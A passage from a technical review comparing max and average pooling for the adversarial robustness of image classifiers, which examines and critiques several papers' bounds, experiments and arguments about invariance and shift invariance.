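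Max pooling did better than reading the value at a fixed position in eleven of the fifteen comparisons, even though its squared error should be larger, at least in flat windows. This is consistent with the maximum's error being mostly a constant offset. It also suggests that average pooling resists perturbations better here because it cancels noise, rather than because the maximum is unusually bad. Using average pooling in all the downsampling layers as well made little further difference.

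This is good evidence about random noise. Kim and colleagues list adversarial perturbations among the things their study leaves out.

### A bound for whole feature maps

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make the most developed argument for average pooling in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*. Their argument concerns global pooling of the last feature maps, just before the classifier. They conclude that larger feature maps improve robustness if average pooling follows, but not if max pooling does.

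Let $g(x)$ be one of those feature maps, with height $H$ and width $W$, and let $\Delta=g(x+\delta)-g(x)$ be the change that random noise $\delta$ causes in it. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the $HW$ entries of $\Delta$ are independent, average to zero over the noise, and lie between $a$ and $b$. It then gives conditions under which the pooled value changes by $\gamma$ or more with a probability of at most $p$. For average pooling the condition is

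$$2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2HW\gamma^2}{(b-a)^2}\Big)\le p,$$

and for max pooling it is

$$\frac{b-a}{\gamma}\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(2HW)}\le p.$$

The first condition follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. The inequality applies directly because a perturbation changes the mean by the average of the changes to the individual values.

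The proof for max pooling has three steps. First, the maximum changes by at most the largest absolute entry of $\Delta$. Second, Hoeffding's lemma limits how heavy the tails of each entry can be, and summing over all $HW$ entries shows that the expected value of this largest absolute entry is at most $(b-a)\sqrt{\ln(2HW)/2}$. Third, because the largest absolute entry is never negative, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that it reaches $\gamma$ by its expected value divided by $\gamma$.

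Solving both conditions for $\gamma$ shows how they depend on the size of the map. With $b-a=0.2$ and $p=0.1$, the smallest thresholds are:

| Feature map | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.061 | 2.63 |
| 8×8 | 0.031 | 3.12 |
| 16×16 | 0.015 | 3.53 |

Doubling the height and width of the maps halves the threshold for average pooling and slightly raises it for max pooling. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a dilemma for max pooling, because larger maps let a network fit the data better but make it less stable.

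The proposition's result for average pooling is sound under its assumptions, but its result for max pooling adds almost nothing to those assumptions. Errors that average to zero and lie between $a$ and $b$ can never be larger than $b-a$, so in this example the maximum cannot change by more than 0.2, whatever the size of the map. The formula, however, gives thresholds above 2.6. For any map with four or more values, its threshold is higher than $b-a$.

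Both conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so the maximum may still be stable if the second one fails. Part of the contrast between the columns comes from the proof, because Markov's inequality gives a much looser bound than Hoeffding's.

The first step of the proof for max pooling is exact only for flat maps. If the largest value exceeds every other value by more than $b-a$, none of them can overtake it, so the maximum changes by the same amount as that one entry, regardless of the other entries or the size of the map. When all the values are tied, the true error does grow with the number of values, as the figures for Gaussian noise show, so the proposition gives the correct trend for flat maps. But a trained network's last feature maps, where a high value marks a detected feature, may not be flat.

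Xu and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. The argument requires the values in a feature map to be independent, which they rarely are, because neighbouring values depend on overlapping patches of the image. In the last layer, each patch can cover the whole image. Larger maps can also widen the range $b-a$, which reduces the gain from averaging.

They illustrate the proposition with an untrained network that has four convolutional layers with random weights, followed by average or max pooling. The input is an image of zeros plus noise drawn uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.1. They repeated the test with 1,000 noise samples and four ways of setting the weights. With average pooling, the noise changed the output only slightly, and the change shrank as the feature map grew. Max pooling did little to reduce the change. But an image of zeros produces feature maps of zeros, in which all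 values tie, so the test covers only the worst case for max pooling. The image also contains no signal, so the test cannot show whether averaging removes more noise than signal.

### From random noise to attacks

An attacker keeps errors from canceling in the average by pushing them in the same direction. If each of the 64 values in an 8×8 map moves up or down by 0.1 at random, their mean typically moves by 0.0125, but if all 64 move up by 0.1, the mean moves by 0.1.

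*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) describes the same effect in a single artificial neuron. A neuron with $d$ inputs usually starts training with weights of typical size $1/\sqrt d$, which keeps its output at a stable scale. Random input changes of size ε then move the output by about ε, because they mostly cancel. An attacker who matches each change to the sign of its weight moves the output by about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, which is 55 times as much for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same $\sqrt d$ growth for a wide class of ReLU networks before training, almost regardless of architecture. They find that it persists after training unless strong regularisation dampens it, so a network can be very stable under random noise and still be easy to attack.

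Average pooling may keep some advantage because the attacker controls pixels, not feature values, and may be unable to push every position of a feature map in the same direction at full strength within the pixel budget. The attacker can raise a global maximum by raising one position anywhere in the map, whereas raising the mean by the same amount takes a change spread over the whole map. Lowering the maximum is harder than raising it, since the attacker has to lower every value close to the maximum. The balance of these effects depends on the trained weights, so it has to be measured in experiments under attack.

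### Adversarially trained networks

Xu and colleagues compared global average pooling with global max pooling in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained the network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its perturbed copy. They attacked it using PGD with 20 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They varied the size of the last feature maps by changing the strides of the network's four stages. The default strides are 1-2-2-2, and smaller strides produce larger maps. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

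| Strides | Last map | Clean, average | Clean, max | Robust, average | Robust, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2-2 | 2×2 | 78.53 | 79.36 | 49.05 | 47.30 |
| 1-2-2-2 | 4×4 | 82.56 | 81.49 | 53.50 | 53.29 |
| 1-1-2-2 | 8×8 | 84.13 | 81.12 | 55.37 | 52.87 |
| 1-1-1-2 | 16×16 | 82.65 | 78.59 | 54.96 | 50.17 |

With the default strides, max and average pooling are practically equal in robust accuracy. Average pooling leads by 2.5 points on 8×8 maps and by 4.8 points on 16×16 maps, which is the pattern Xu and colleagues predicted.

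Much of that lead exists without an attack. On 8×8 maps, the network with average pooling is three points more accurate on clean images. Under attack it keeps 65.8% of its clean accuracy, and the network with max pooling keeps 65.2%. On 16×16 maps the shares are 66.5% and 63.8%, but this difference in resistance accounts for only about half of the gap. As the maps grow, the share rises at every step with average pooling, from 62.5% to 66.5%, but doesn't fall steadily with max pooling, where it goes from 59.6% to 65.4%, 65.2% and 63.8%. The experiment therefore supports the claim about average pooling better than the claim about max pooling.

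The lower clean accuracy may come from training, because global max pooling passes the gradient back to only one of the 256 values in a 16×16 map.

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ViT-tiny, a small vision transformer, and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 128×128 pixels. Either halving the transformer's patch size or doubling the image's height and width changes the grid of patches from 4×4 to 8×8.

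| Network and data | Clean, average | Clean, max | Robust, average | Robust, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny, CIFAR-10 | 66.97 | 65.58 | 34.15 | 33.03 |
| ViT-tiny, half patch size | 72.69 | 68.40 | 36.12 | 31.95 |
| ViT-tiny, enlarged image | 73.16 | 69.06 | 37.45 | 34.03 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNette | 87.47 | 84.05 | 47.13 | 41.15 |
| VGG19, ImageNette | 79.62 | 71.46 | 39.19 | 32.69 |

Average pooling does better in every row. The ImageNette results are the strongest evidence, because the difference remains after adjusting for clean accuracy. The ResNet-18 keeps 53.9% of its clean accuracy with average pooling and 49.0% with max pooling. When Xu and colleagues enlarged the feature maps further on ImageNette, the networks with max pooling failed to train at all. The transformer results are less consistent. Smaller patches lowered robust accuracy with max pooling, as expected from the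 argument about map size, but enlarging the image raised it by a point.

The paper doesn't report the spread between training runs for any of these comparisons, so the gap of 0.21 points at the default strides could easily be chance. The comparisons also use only one attack, PGD. Xu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the stride settings only with average pooling, where robust accuracy at the default strides fell from 53.50% under PGD to 49.71% under AutoAttack. That drop is larger than most of the differences between the two kinds of pooling on CIFAR-10.

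Another of their tests casts doubt on the link between the proposition and robustness. The proposition concerns how far the pooled values move, so they built an attack to move those values as far as possible. With average pooling and the default strides, the network still classified 74.93% of the images correctly after 20 steps of this attack, against 53.50% under PGD, which is designed to raise the loss. The attack may have optimised poorly. If it didn't, the result means that the direction in which pooled values move matters more than the distance, and the proposition covers only the distance.

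### Pooling inside the network

All of these swaps change only the last, global pooling step, so they don't directly test max pooling inside a network, where designers usually put it. The same paper also has contrary evidence from VGG16, in which Xu and colleagues kept the max pooling layers and put average pooling at the end. Reducing two of the strides from 2 to 1, which enlarges the maps that later max pooling layers receive, raised robust accuracy from 43.28% to 48.61% and clean accuracy from 79.61% to 84.47%. Larger maps before max pooling are evidently not harmful in themselves.

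Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much damage an attack does at each layer of the network. For each layer, they trained a generator that turns the layer's output back into a natural-looking image and keeps the features the classifier uses. They then attacked the classifier, generated an image from each layer's output, and gave that image to the classifier. They used the drop in accuracy from one layer to the next to measure the damage at that layer.

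They applied this to a network for MNIST digits under 40 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. In the adversarially trained version, accuracy fell by 1.1 and 1.3 points at the two convolutional layers that include max pooling, and by 0.1 points at the convolutional layer between them. Zheng and colleagues suspected that max pooling makes these layers vulnerable because it discards three of every four values. They found that using average pooling instead improved robustness on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

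The result favours average pooling, but the explanation given for it is weak. The largest drops, 4.9 and 2.5 points, came at the first convolution and the first fully connected layer, neither of which has pooling. The two layers blamed for the damage each contain a convolution as well as max pooling, so the method cannot show that max pooling caused it. Average pooling also reduces four numbers to one, so it loses information too, even though every value influences the output.

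Luu and Luu swapped the pooling method in spiking networks and got the opposite result under PGD. Their networks had no adversarial training, so each finding can be true for the networks tested.

### Averaging over the patches of a transformer

*Pool Me Wisely* allows a more direct check on whether averaging cancels an attacker's changes, because it compares averaging over all the patches of an image with reading a single vector, the class token. Many vision transformers add this token to collect information for the classifier. According to the paper's bounds, averaging over 100 patches should be ten times as stable as reading the class token alone.

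The experiment kept the pretrained transformer fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top and any pooling weights. The figures are FGSM success rates in per cent, so lower means more robust.

| Data | ε | Class token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3/255 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 29.4 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3/255 | 34.3 | 32.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.0 | 41.4 |

Averaging beats the single class token by 1.2 to 2.6 points in three of the four rows and trails it by less than half a point in the fourth. These differences are far from tenfold. Attention has already let the class token draw on the whole image, unlike an ordinary patch, so some averaging may have happened before the pooling. But in the same three rows where averaging beat the class token, the maximum, which involves no cancellation, did better than the mean.

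The same paper measured how far Gaussian noise in the input moves the pooled vector. The vector moved a lot with sum pooling and stayed stable with average pooling. But summing instead of averaging enlarges the signal and the noise by the same factor, so this difference doesn't indicate which is more robust.

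## Different inputs that max pooling cannot tell apart

A classifier can also fail by reacting too little, as when someone redraws a 3 as an 8 and the network still classifies it as a 3. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. It produces the same output as the original, at the final decision or at a chosen layer, although a person would label the two differently. A set of clearly different inputs that share one output is a blind spot. Robust accuracy doesn't measure this failure, because it counts an unchanged prediction as a success.

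A classifier should give some different inputs the same output, such as two images of a cat in which only the cat's position has changed, by three pixels. Even this invariance may be harmful, though, if it narrows the margin between classes.

### What the maximum and the mean each lose

In the example window of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, changing the three smaller values doesn't affect the max pooling output unless one rises above 0.9. Many changes also leave the mean the same, but they have to cancel out. If one value rises by 0.3, the others must fall by 0.3 in total.

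| Window | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.375 |
| 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| 0.375, 0.375, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The first three windows have the same maximum, so max pooling gives the same output for a lone peak as for a patch that is high everywhere. Average pooling gives those three different outputs, but it gives the first window the same output as the last two, one of which is flat.

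Suppose all values are zero or higher, as they are after ReLU. The windows with maximum $M$ form four cubes of side $M$, one for each position that can hold the largest value, with a total volume of $4M^3$. The windows whose values add up to $S$, and so have a mean of $S/4$, form a tetrahedron of volume $S^3/3$. For the example window, the volumes are 2.92 for the maximum and 1.13 for the mean. For a window of four 0.5s, they are 0.5 and 2.67. The set of windows with the same maximum is larger than the set with the same mean when the mean is below about 57% of the maximum.

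When one value in a window is much larger than the rest, the others can vary widely without changing the max pooling output, as long as they stay below the maximum. Max pooling resists perturbations best in these windows, but it also fails to distinguish more inputs there, because a change below the maximum is lost whether it is noise or part of the object.

Other ways of shrinking the map have the same problem. Subsampling discards three of the four values, however large they are. A strided convolution with one filter gives the same output after any change that leaves its weighted sum the same. In general, any continuous function that turns many freely varying numbers into fewer numbers must give some different inputs the same output.

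### Zhao and Li's counting argument

Zhao and Li (2020), in *Exploiting Vulnerability of Pooling in Convolutional Neural Networks by Strict Layer-Output Manipulation*, base two types of attack on this loss of information. A type I attack changes the image a lot while the network's interpretation stays almost the same. A type II attack, the familiar kind, alters the interpretation with a small change to the image. For both, they search for an image whose output at one chosen layer matches a target. In type I the target is the layer's output for the original image, and in type II it is the output for an image of another class. If the match is exact, all later layers compute the same results too.

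To show when such matches should exist, they count values. Take an input with $c$ channels, each $a$ values high and wide, so $ca^2$ values in all. A convolution with $k$ filters, padded to preserve the size, turns these into $ka^2$ values, and pooling with window and stride $n$ leaves $ka^2/n^2$. There are fewer outputs than inputs when

$$\frac{ka^2}{n^2}<ca^2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k<c\,n^2 .$$

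With 2×2 pooling, this holds whenever the convolution has fewer than four times as many filters as input channels. Zhao and Li note that VGG and ResNet usually have one or two times as many. Without pooling, the convolution would need to have fewer filters than input channels, which is rare in such networks. Zhao and Li conclude that pooling is more vulnerable than convolution.

Zhao and Li state that the condition is the same for max and average pooling. It also holds for a convolution with stride $n$, which outputs the same number of values, $ka^2/n^2$. They are therefore comparing layers that shrink the feature map with layers that don't, regardless of whether the layers take a maximum.

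The condition also applies to only one convolution at a time, whereas an attacker changes the image. VGG16, one of the networks attacked, takes a 224×224 image, which has 150,528 colour values. The table gives the number of values left after each pooling layer in VGG16.

| Pooling layer | Values in its output | Share of the image's values |
|---|---|---|
| First | 802,816 | 533% |
| Second | 401,408 | 267% |
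| Third | 200,704 | 133% |
| Fourth | 100,352 | 67% |
| Fifth | 25,088 | 17% |

All five layers meet Zhao and Li's condition, but only the last two output fewer values than the image contains. Different images can still produce the same output at an earlier layer, because a pooled value of zero after ReLU shows only that the filter had no positive response anywhere in the window. Counting the output values is not enough to prove that this happens.

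Zhao and Li tested the attack on MNIST, ImageNet and the driving-scene dataset KITTI, with up to 30,000 search steps per image. Their type I examples are noise-like images that the network assigns to a class with high confidence. This is an error, but a milder one than still labeling an image a 3 after it has been redrawn as an 8.

They then compared six layers of a small digit classifier: two convolutions, two ReLU steps and two max pooling layers. Each search started from the same data and ran for 800 steps. In type I, the image could change most when matching a pooling layer's output, less when matching a ReLU output, and least when matching a convolution's output. Type II gave the same ranking. The attack also worked better at the second pooling layer than at the first.

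We would expect this ranking from the order of the layers. Within each block, ReLU follows the convolution and pooling follows ReLU, so any image that matches the convolution's output also matches the pooled output, but the reverse need not hold. A later layer is never harder to match than an earlier one, whatever it computes. A fairer test would put average pooling or a strided convolution in the same place, but Zhao and Li didn't include one. They also report no success rates, because their search almost always reaches the intended class eventually and they had not yet found a suitable way to measure the quality of the resulting images.

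Their explanation of type II attacks is even weaker. They argue that convolutions amplify noise by a factor of up to $m^2K$ per layer, where $m$ is the filter's width and $K$ its largest absolute weight, and that pooling lets an attacker exploit this. For a 3×3 filter with $K=0.2$, the formula gives 1.8. But they seem to assume that the errors are independent, and if so, a single-channel filter like this multiplies the errors' standard deviation by at most 0.6, so the noise shrinks. Any amplification would also come from the convolutions, not the pooling.

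### Blind spots in networks without max pooling

Jacobsen and colleagues found that very different images can get the same scores from a network that loses no information until its last step. Every layer of this network can run backwards, and its final layer has as many values as the image. The classifier uses 1,000 of these values as scores for the ImageNet classes and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the ignored values from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second one but had exactly the scores of the first. The network was competitive for its time, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, between those of VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%). A gradient-guided search found the same failure in ResNet-152, with approximately equal scores.

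Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues extended this to a vision transformer in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023). Their method starts from one image, say a goose, and moves step by step towards another, say a dog. At each step it removes the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence in "goose", and adds a small correction if needed. They applied it to about 1,000 ImageNet images with five targets each. Along straight lines from the starting images to the final images it produced, the average confidence in the original class was 0.96 for ResNet-50 and 0.94 for the transformer.

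The end points were nearly indistinguishable from the target images. For ResNet-50, the largest change to any colour value averaged 0.046, or about 12/255. The final "goose" is thus also an ordinary adversarial example, an image of a dog with a small perturbation. Jacobsen and colleagues had already pointed out that the two failures can be the same image described from different starting points. The later work adds the unbroken path of high confidence between those points.

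Blind spots can therefore occur without max pooling. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute them to the cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. They propose adding a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the ignored values, and training the network to make that classifier fail.

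The loss may not be the whole cause either. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues adjusted noise until a network's activations at one layer matched those for a natural image, then asked people to assign the result to one of 16 categories. For late layers, people did little better than chance, even when the network had been trained without labels. Other networks usually failed to recognise these images too, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this by showing that images matched to late layers of several convolutional networks together can be recognisable, while those matched to a single network remain unrecognisable.

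### How training for robustness can enlarge a blind spot

A classifier can resist small perturbations by ignoring them. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, using a threshold of 0.5. This removes most small changes before they reach the network, but it can also make an image that a person reads as a 1 identical to one that a person reads as a 4. Max pooling similarly ignores changes to values that stay below a threshold, but its threshold is the largest value in the window.

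Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show how a perturbation budget can create this problem. Suppose the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into a 5 has size $\varepsilon^*$. If a network gives the same answer for every change within a budget larger than $\varepsilon^*$, it must classify that 5 as a 3. If the budget is smaller than $\varepsilon^*$, changes that exceed the budget but leave the digit a 3 may still fool the network. A distance between images that matched human judgement would remove this dilemma, but they prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task.

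They tested this on MNIST by altering digits by a limited amount and asking 40 people to label the results. For images that people labelled differently after the change, the table shows the percentage on which each network agreed with the new label. In the first row, a small number of pixels, typically about 25, could be changed in any way.

| Alteration | No defence | Trained for ℓ∞ 0.3 | Trained for ℓ2 2 |
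|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels | 80 | 56 | 27 |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 33 | 0 | 5 |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.4 | 51 | 16 | 19 |

Both defended networks did worse than the undefended one in every row. The 0.3 row is based on a few dozen images at most, because the automated method changed the label people gave in only 21 of 100 cases. The pattern also held across networks trained with a range of budgets, including budgets below 0.1.

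A network can be provably robust and still give the same label to images that people label differently. One network had a certified accuracy of at least 87% for any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that perturbations up to 0.4 never change the right label.

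These networks differ in more than their pooling. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, with two max pooling layers, and varied only the training. They tested on digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand, and on PGD perturbations with a budget of 0.3. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

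| Training | Clean digits | PGD | Digits with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Adversarial | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, then on altered digits | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Both together | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the altered digits by 22 points with no change to the pooling. Training on both adversarial examples and altered digits recovered more than half of that loss and kept most of the resistance to PGD. People had to label the altered training digits. When Rauter and colleagues used the original labels instead, the ordinary network's clean accuracy fell to 7.9%.

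The evidence on natural images is less uniform. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured confidence across triangles formed by blending an original image with two of their end points. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's average confidence in the original class from 0.56 to 0.83, so the region it assigns to that class grew. The transformer's average confidence fell from 0.68 to 0.59, though its confidence in the unaltered images also fell.

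Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made their matched images easier for people to recognise. This need not contradict Tramèr and colleagues' result, because the two studies examined different things. Feather and colleagues matched activations inside the network without limiting how much the image changed, while Tramèr and colleagues examined the network's final decision within a perturbation budget. A network's features can become more like human perception while its decisions stay constant over too wide a region.

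Feather and colleagues also tested an AlexNet modified to reduce aliasing. Images matched at its middle layers were much more recognisable, but those matched at its last layers were hardly better. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* reports a similar pattern for sound, where reducing the aliasing from pooling helped but signals matched at the deepest layers were still unrecognisable. How a network pools therefore affects which differences between inputs it ignores, though later layers ignore further differences.

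### Hinton's objection and capsule networks

The best-known complaint about lost information is that pooling discards the positions of features. In *Geoffrey Hinton AMA*, a copy of answers he had given online by 2014, Hinton (2016) calls pooling "a big mistake" and adds that "the fact that it works so well is a disaster". He argues that when pooling windows don't overlap, the network loses the positions it needs to check whether the parts of an object fit together, such as whether two eyes and a mouth are arranged as a face.

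Hinton grants that overlapping windows can preserve position. Suppose a row of values contains a single strong one. If the windows cover positions 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, max pooling gives the same output whether the strong value is at position 3 or 4. If they cover 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, the outputs differ, because a strong value at position 3 appears in two of them and one at position 4 appears in only one. Average pooling behaves the same way with both sets of windows, so the objection applies to pooling in general.

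Having many filters can also preserve position. In *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations*, Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013) studied pooling over groups of random filters that each cover the whole input. They proved that if an input has $N$ values, $4N$ pooled outputs are almost certain to determine it except for its overall sign, which is lost because the pooling uses absolute values. This holds for both max and sum pooling, whatever the size of the groups. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary classifiers, whose trained convolutional filters are small and far from random, but it shows that pooling need not destroy information when there are enough outputs.

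Hinton proposed capsules as an alternative. A capsule is a group of units that represents whether an object is present and its pose, meaning its position, orientation and scale. Capsules for parts predict the pose of the whole object, and the network searches for predictions that agree. If losing position information were a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, capsule networks should resist attacks much better than networks with max pooling.

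Capsule networks have shown little lasting advantage against adversarial attacks. *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Michels, Uelwer and colleagues, 2019) found that several attacks fooled them as easily as convolutional networks. *CapsAttacks* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2019) showed that changes designed to be imperceptible could make them misclassify German traffic signs. A survey, *Learning with Capsules* (2022), describes a more favourable result on CIFAR-10, where a capsule network kept 17.3% accuracy under PGD while convolutional networks fell to zero. The capsule network's accuracy dropped to 4.83% when the attackers targeted the capsules' predictions directly.

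Capsules don't clearly help with changes of position either. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) tested geometric distortions and overlapping digits rather than adversarial perturbations. A simple convolutional network did better than the capsule network, and the step that searches for agreement among predictions reduced robustness. Capsule networks differ from ordinary ones in their layers, loss and training, so these results can't isolate the effect of pooling. But they make it unlikely that preserving position is enough to stop attacks.

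## Whether shift invariance itself lowers robustness

Some researchers suspect that shift invariance, rather than taking the maximum, lowers robustness. If a classifier must give every shifted copy of an image the same label, each class takes up more of the space of possible images, and a smaller perturbation may be enough to change the predicted class. If they are right, max pooling lowers robustness only to the extent that it makes a network shift-invariant.

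### How much shift invariance max pooling provides

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) uses the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 as an example. Max pooling with a window of two and stride 2 turns it into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one position, and the value that drops off one end re-enters at the other, the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. With stride 1, the output is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and it shifts along with the row. Subsampling breaks the invariance because stride 2 keeps only every second value of the stride-1 output, and the shift determines whether those values include the zeros. Average pooling with stride 2 has the same problem, giving 0, 1, 0, 1 before the shift and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 after it.

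In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) show that if every layer has stride 1, shifting the image only shifts the last feature maps, so global pooling gives the same result. With subsampling, this holds exactly only for shifts by a multiple of the total subsampling factor. VGG halves the resolution five times, so its factor is 32 and one shift in 1,024 qualifies. The deeper InceptionResNetV2 has a factor of 60, so one in 3,600 does.

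Azulay and Weiss moved 1,000 ImageNet images by one pixel and counted how often the class predicted by pretrained networks from two software packages changed. For ordinary crops, the prediction changed for 5–6% of images with VGG16 and 6–14% with ResNet-50. When they shrank the image and placed it on a black background, the rates rose to 11–18% for VGG16 and 20–29% for ResNet-50. The networks were almost unaffected by shifts of images that resembled their training images and much more sensitive to shifts of unusual ones, so most of their tolerance to shifts seems to come from the training data.

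Zhang measured consistency, how often a network assigns two randomly shifted copies of an image to the same class. On ImageNet, consistency was not clearly linked to the number of max pooling layers.

| Network | Max pooling layers | Other layers that shrink the maps | Clean accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3 | 1 strided convolution | 56.6 | 78.2 |
| VGG16 | 5 | None | 71.6 | 88.5 |
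| ResNet-50 | 1 | 4 strided convolutions | 76.2 | 89.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 | 1 strided convolution, 3 average pooling layers | 74.4 | 88.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0 | 5 strided convolutions | 71.9 | 86.5 |

Real objects also bend, turn and change shape. In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) randomly warped images by up to 10 pixels on ImageNet and 2 on CIFAR-10, and measured how much each layer's output changed. They compared VGG-style networks that differed only in how they shrank their feature maps, and trained each five times. Before training, networks with max pooling were more stable than those with strided convolutions. Training made the pooled networks more sensitive to warping, and both kinds ended up with almost the same pattern of stability across their layers. The same happened on CIFAR-10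 with average pooling and plain subsampling.

Ruderman and colleagues attribute the stability of trained networks largely to smooth filters, whose neighbouring weights are similar and which blur their input much as pooling would. Smoothing the random filters of untrained networks made the networks more stable, and networks trained on tasks with stronger warping learned smoother filters. Max pooling thus affects stability more before training than after it. If shift invariance does harm robustness, removing max pooling may not reduce that harm much.

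### What a shift-invariant linear classifier can use

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that shift invariance can do harm. They begin with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of an image's $d$ pixel values by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. They require it to give the same label to all circular shifts of an image, in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other.

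Let $x^s$ be the image $x$ shifted by $s$ positions, let the weights $w$ have length 1, and define

$$b(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^d x_i ,$$

which is the mean brightness times $\sqrt d$. Over all $d$ shifts, every pixel value visits every position once. The average of the shifted images is therefore a flat image with the same mean brightness as $x$, and the average score is

$$\frac1d\sum_{s=0}^{d-1} w\cdot x^s=b(w)\,b(x).$$

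If every shifted copy lies on the same side of the threshold, so does this average. Two classes can then be separated only if every image in one class has a higher average brightness than every image in the other. The margin, the width of the gap between the classes, is at most $b(w)$ times the difference in $b(x)$. Since $w$ has length 1, $b(w)$ can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when all the weights are equal. The best shift-invariant linear classifier therefore adds up the pixels and ignores their arrangement.

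Singla and colleagues apply this to two classes with one image each. Both images have a single dot in the same place on a grey background of zeros, but the dot is white (value 1) in one and black (value −1) in the other. An ordinary linear classifier can put all its weight on that pixel, which gives a margin of 2. For a 28×28 image, $d=784$ and $\sqrt d=28$, so the two values of $b(x)$ are 1/28 and −1/28, and the margin of a shift-invariant linear classifier is only 2/28, or about 0.07.

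The boundary is halfway between the classes, so the attacker has to cover half the margin. Lowering each of the 784 pixels by 1/784 is enough, and this perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 1/28. The dot is still plainly visible, but the image's mean brightness is now zero.

### The same example with global max pooling

The small margin doesn't follow from shift invariance alone. A counterexample is a small non-linear network with two 1×1 filters, whose weights are 1 and −1, followed by ReLU. One feature map contains the bright pixels and the other the dark ones. The network pools each map to one number and subtracts the second from the first. It is exactly shift-invariant with either kind of global pooling.

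Global average pooling outputs the mean brightness, which gives the fragile classifier described above. With global max pooling, the white dot scores 1. The smallest ℓ2 attack dims the dot from 1 to 0.5 and darkens one other pixel to −0.5, a perturbation of length about 0.71. The table gives the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary.

| Classifier for the two dots | ℓ2 length | Largest change to one pixel |
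|---|---|---|
| Reads only the dot's pixel, not shift-invariant | 1 | 1 |
| Shift-invariant, global max pooling | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Shift-invariant, global average pooling | 0.036 | 0.0013 |

No shift-invariant classifier can guarantee more than 0.71 for both classes, because a white dot and a black dot in different places are only $\sqrt2$ (1.41) apart. Invariance therefore reduces the original ℓ2 distance by less than a third, and averaging accounts for the rest of the loss. Training might not find these weights, however. The comparison also favours max pooling because all the evidence is in one pixel. If the classes were uniformly brighter and uniformly darker than grey by an amount $a$, it would take an ℓ2 perturbation of $28a$ to fool the average-pooled network, but only $2a$ to fool the max-pooled one.

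### Extending the argument to very wide networks

Singla and colleagues also prove a result for neural networks, using the theory of infinite width. In an extremely wide network, each weight barely moves during training, and the trained network approaches a fixed formula that scores a new image by its similarity to each training image. The architecture determines the similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel.

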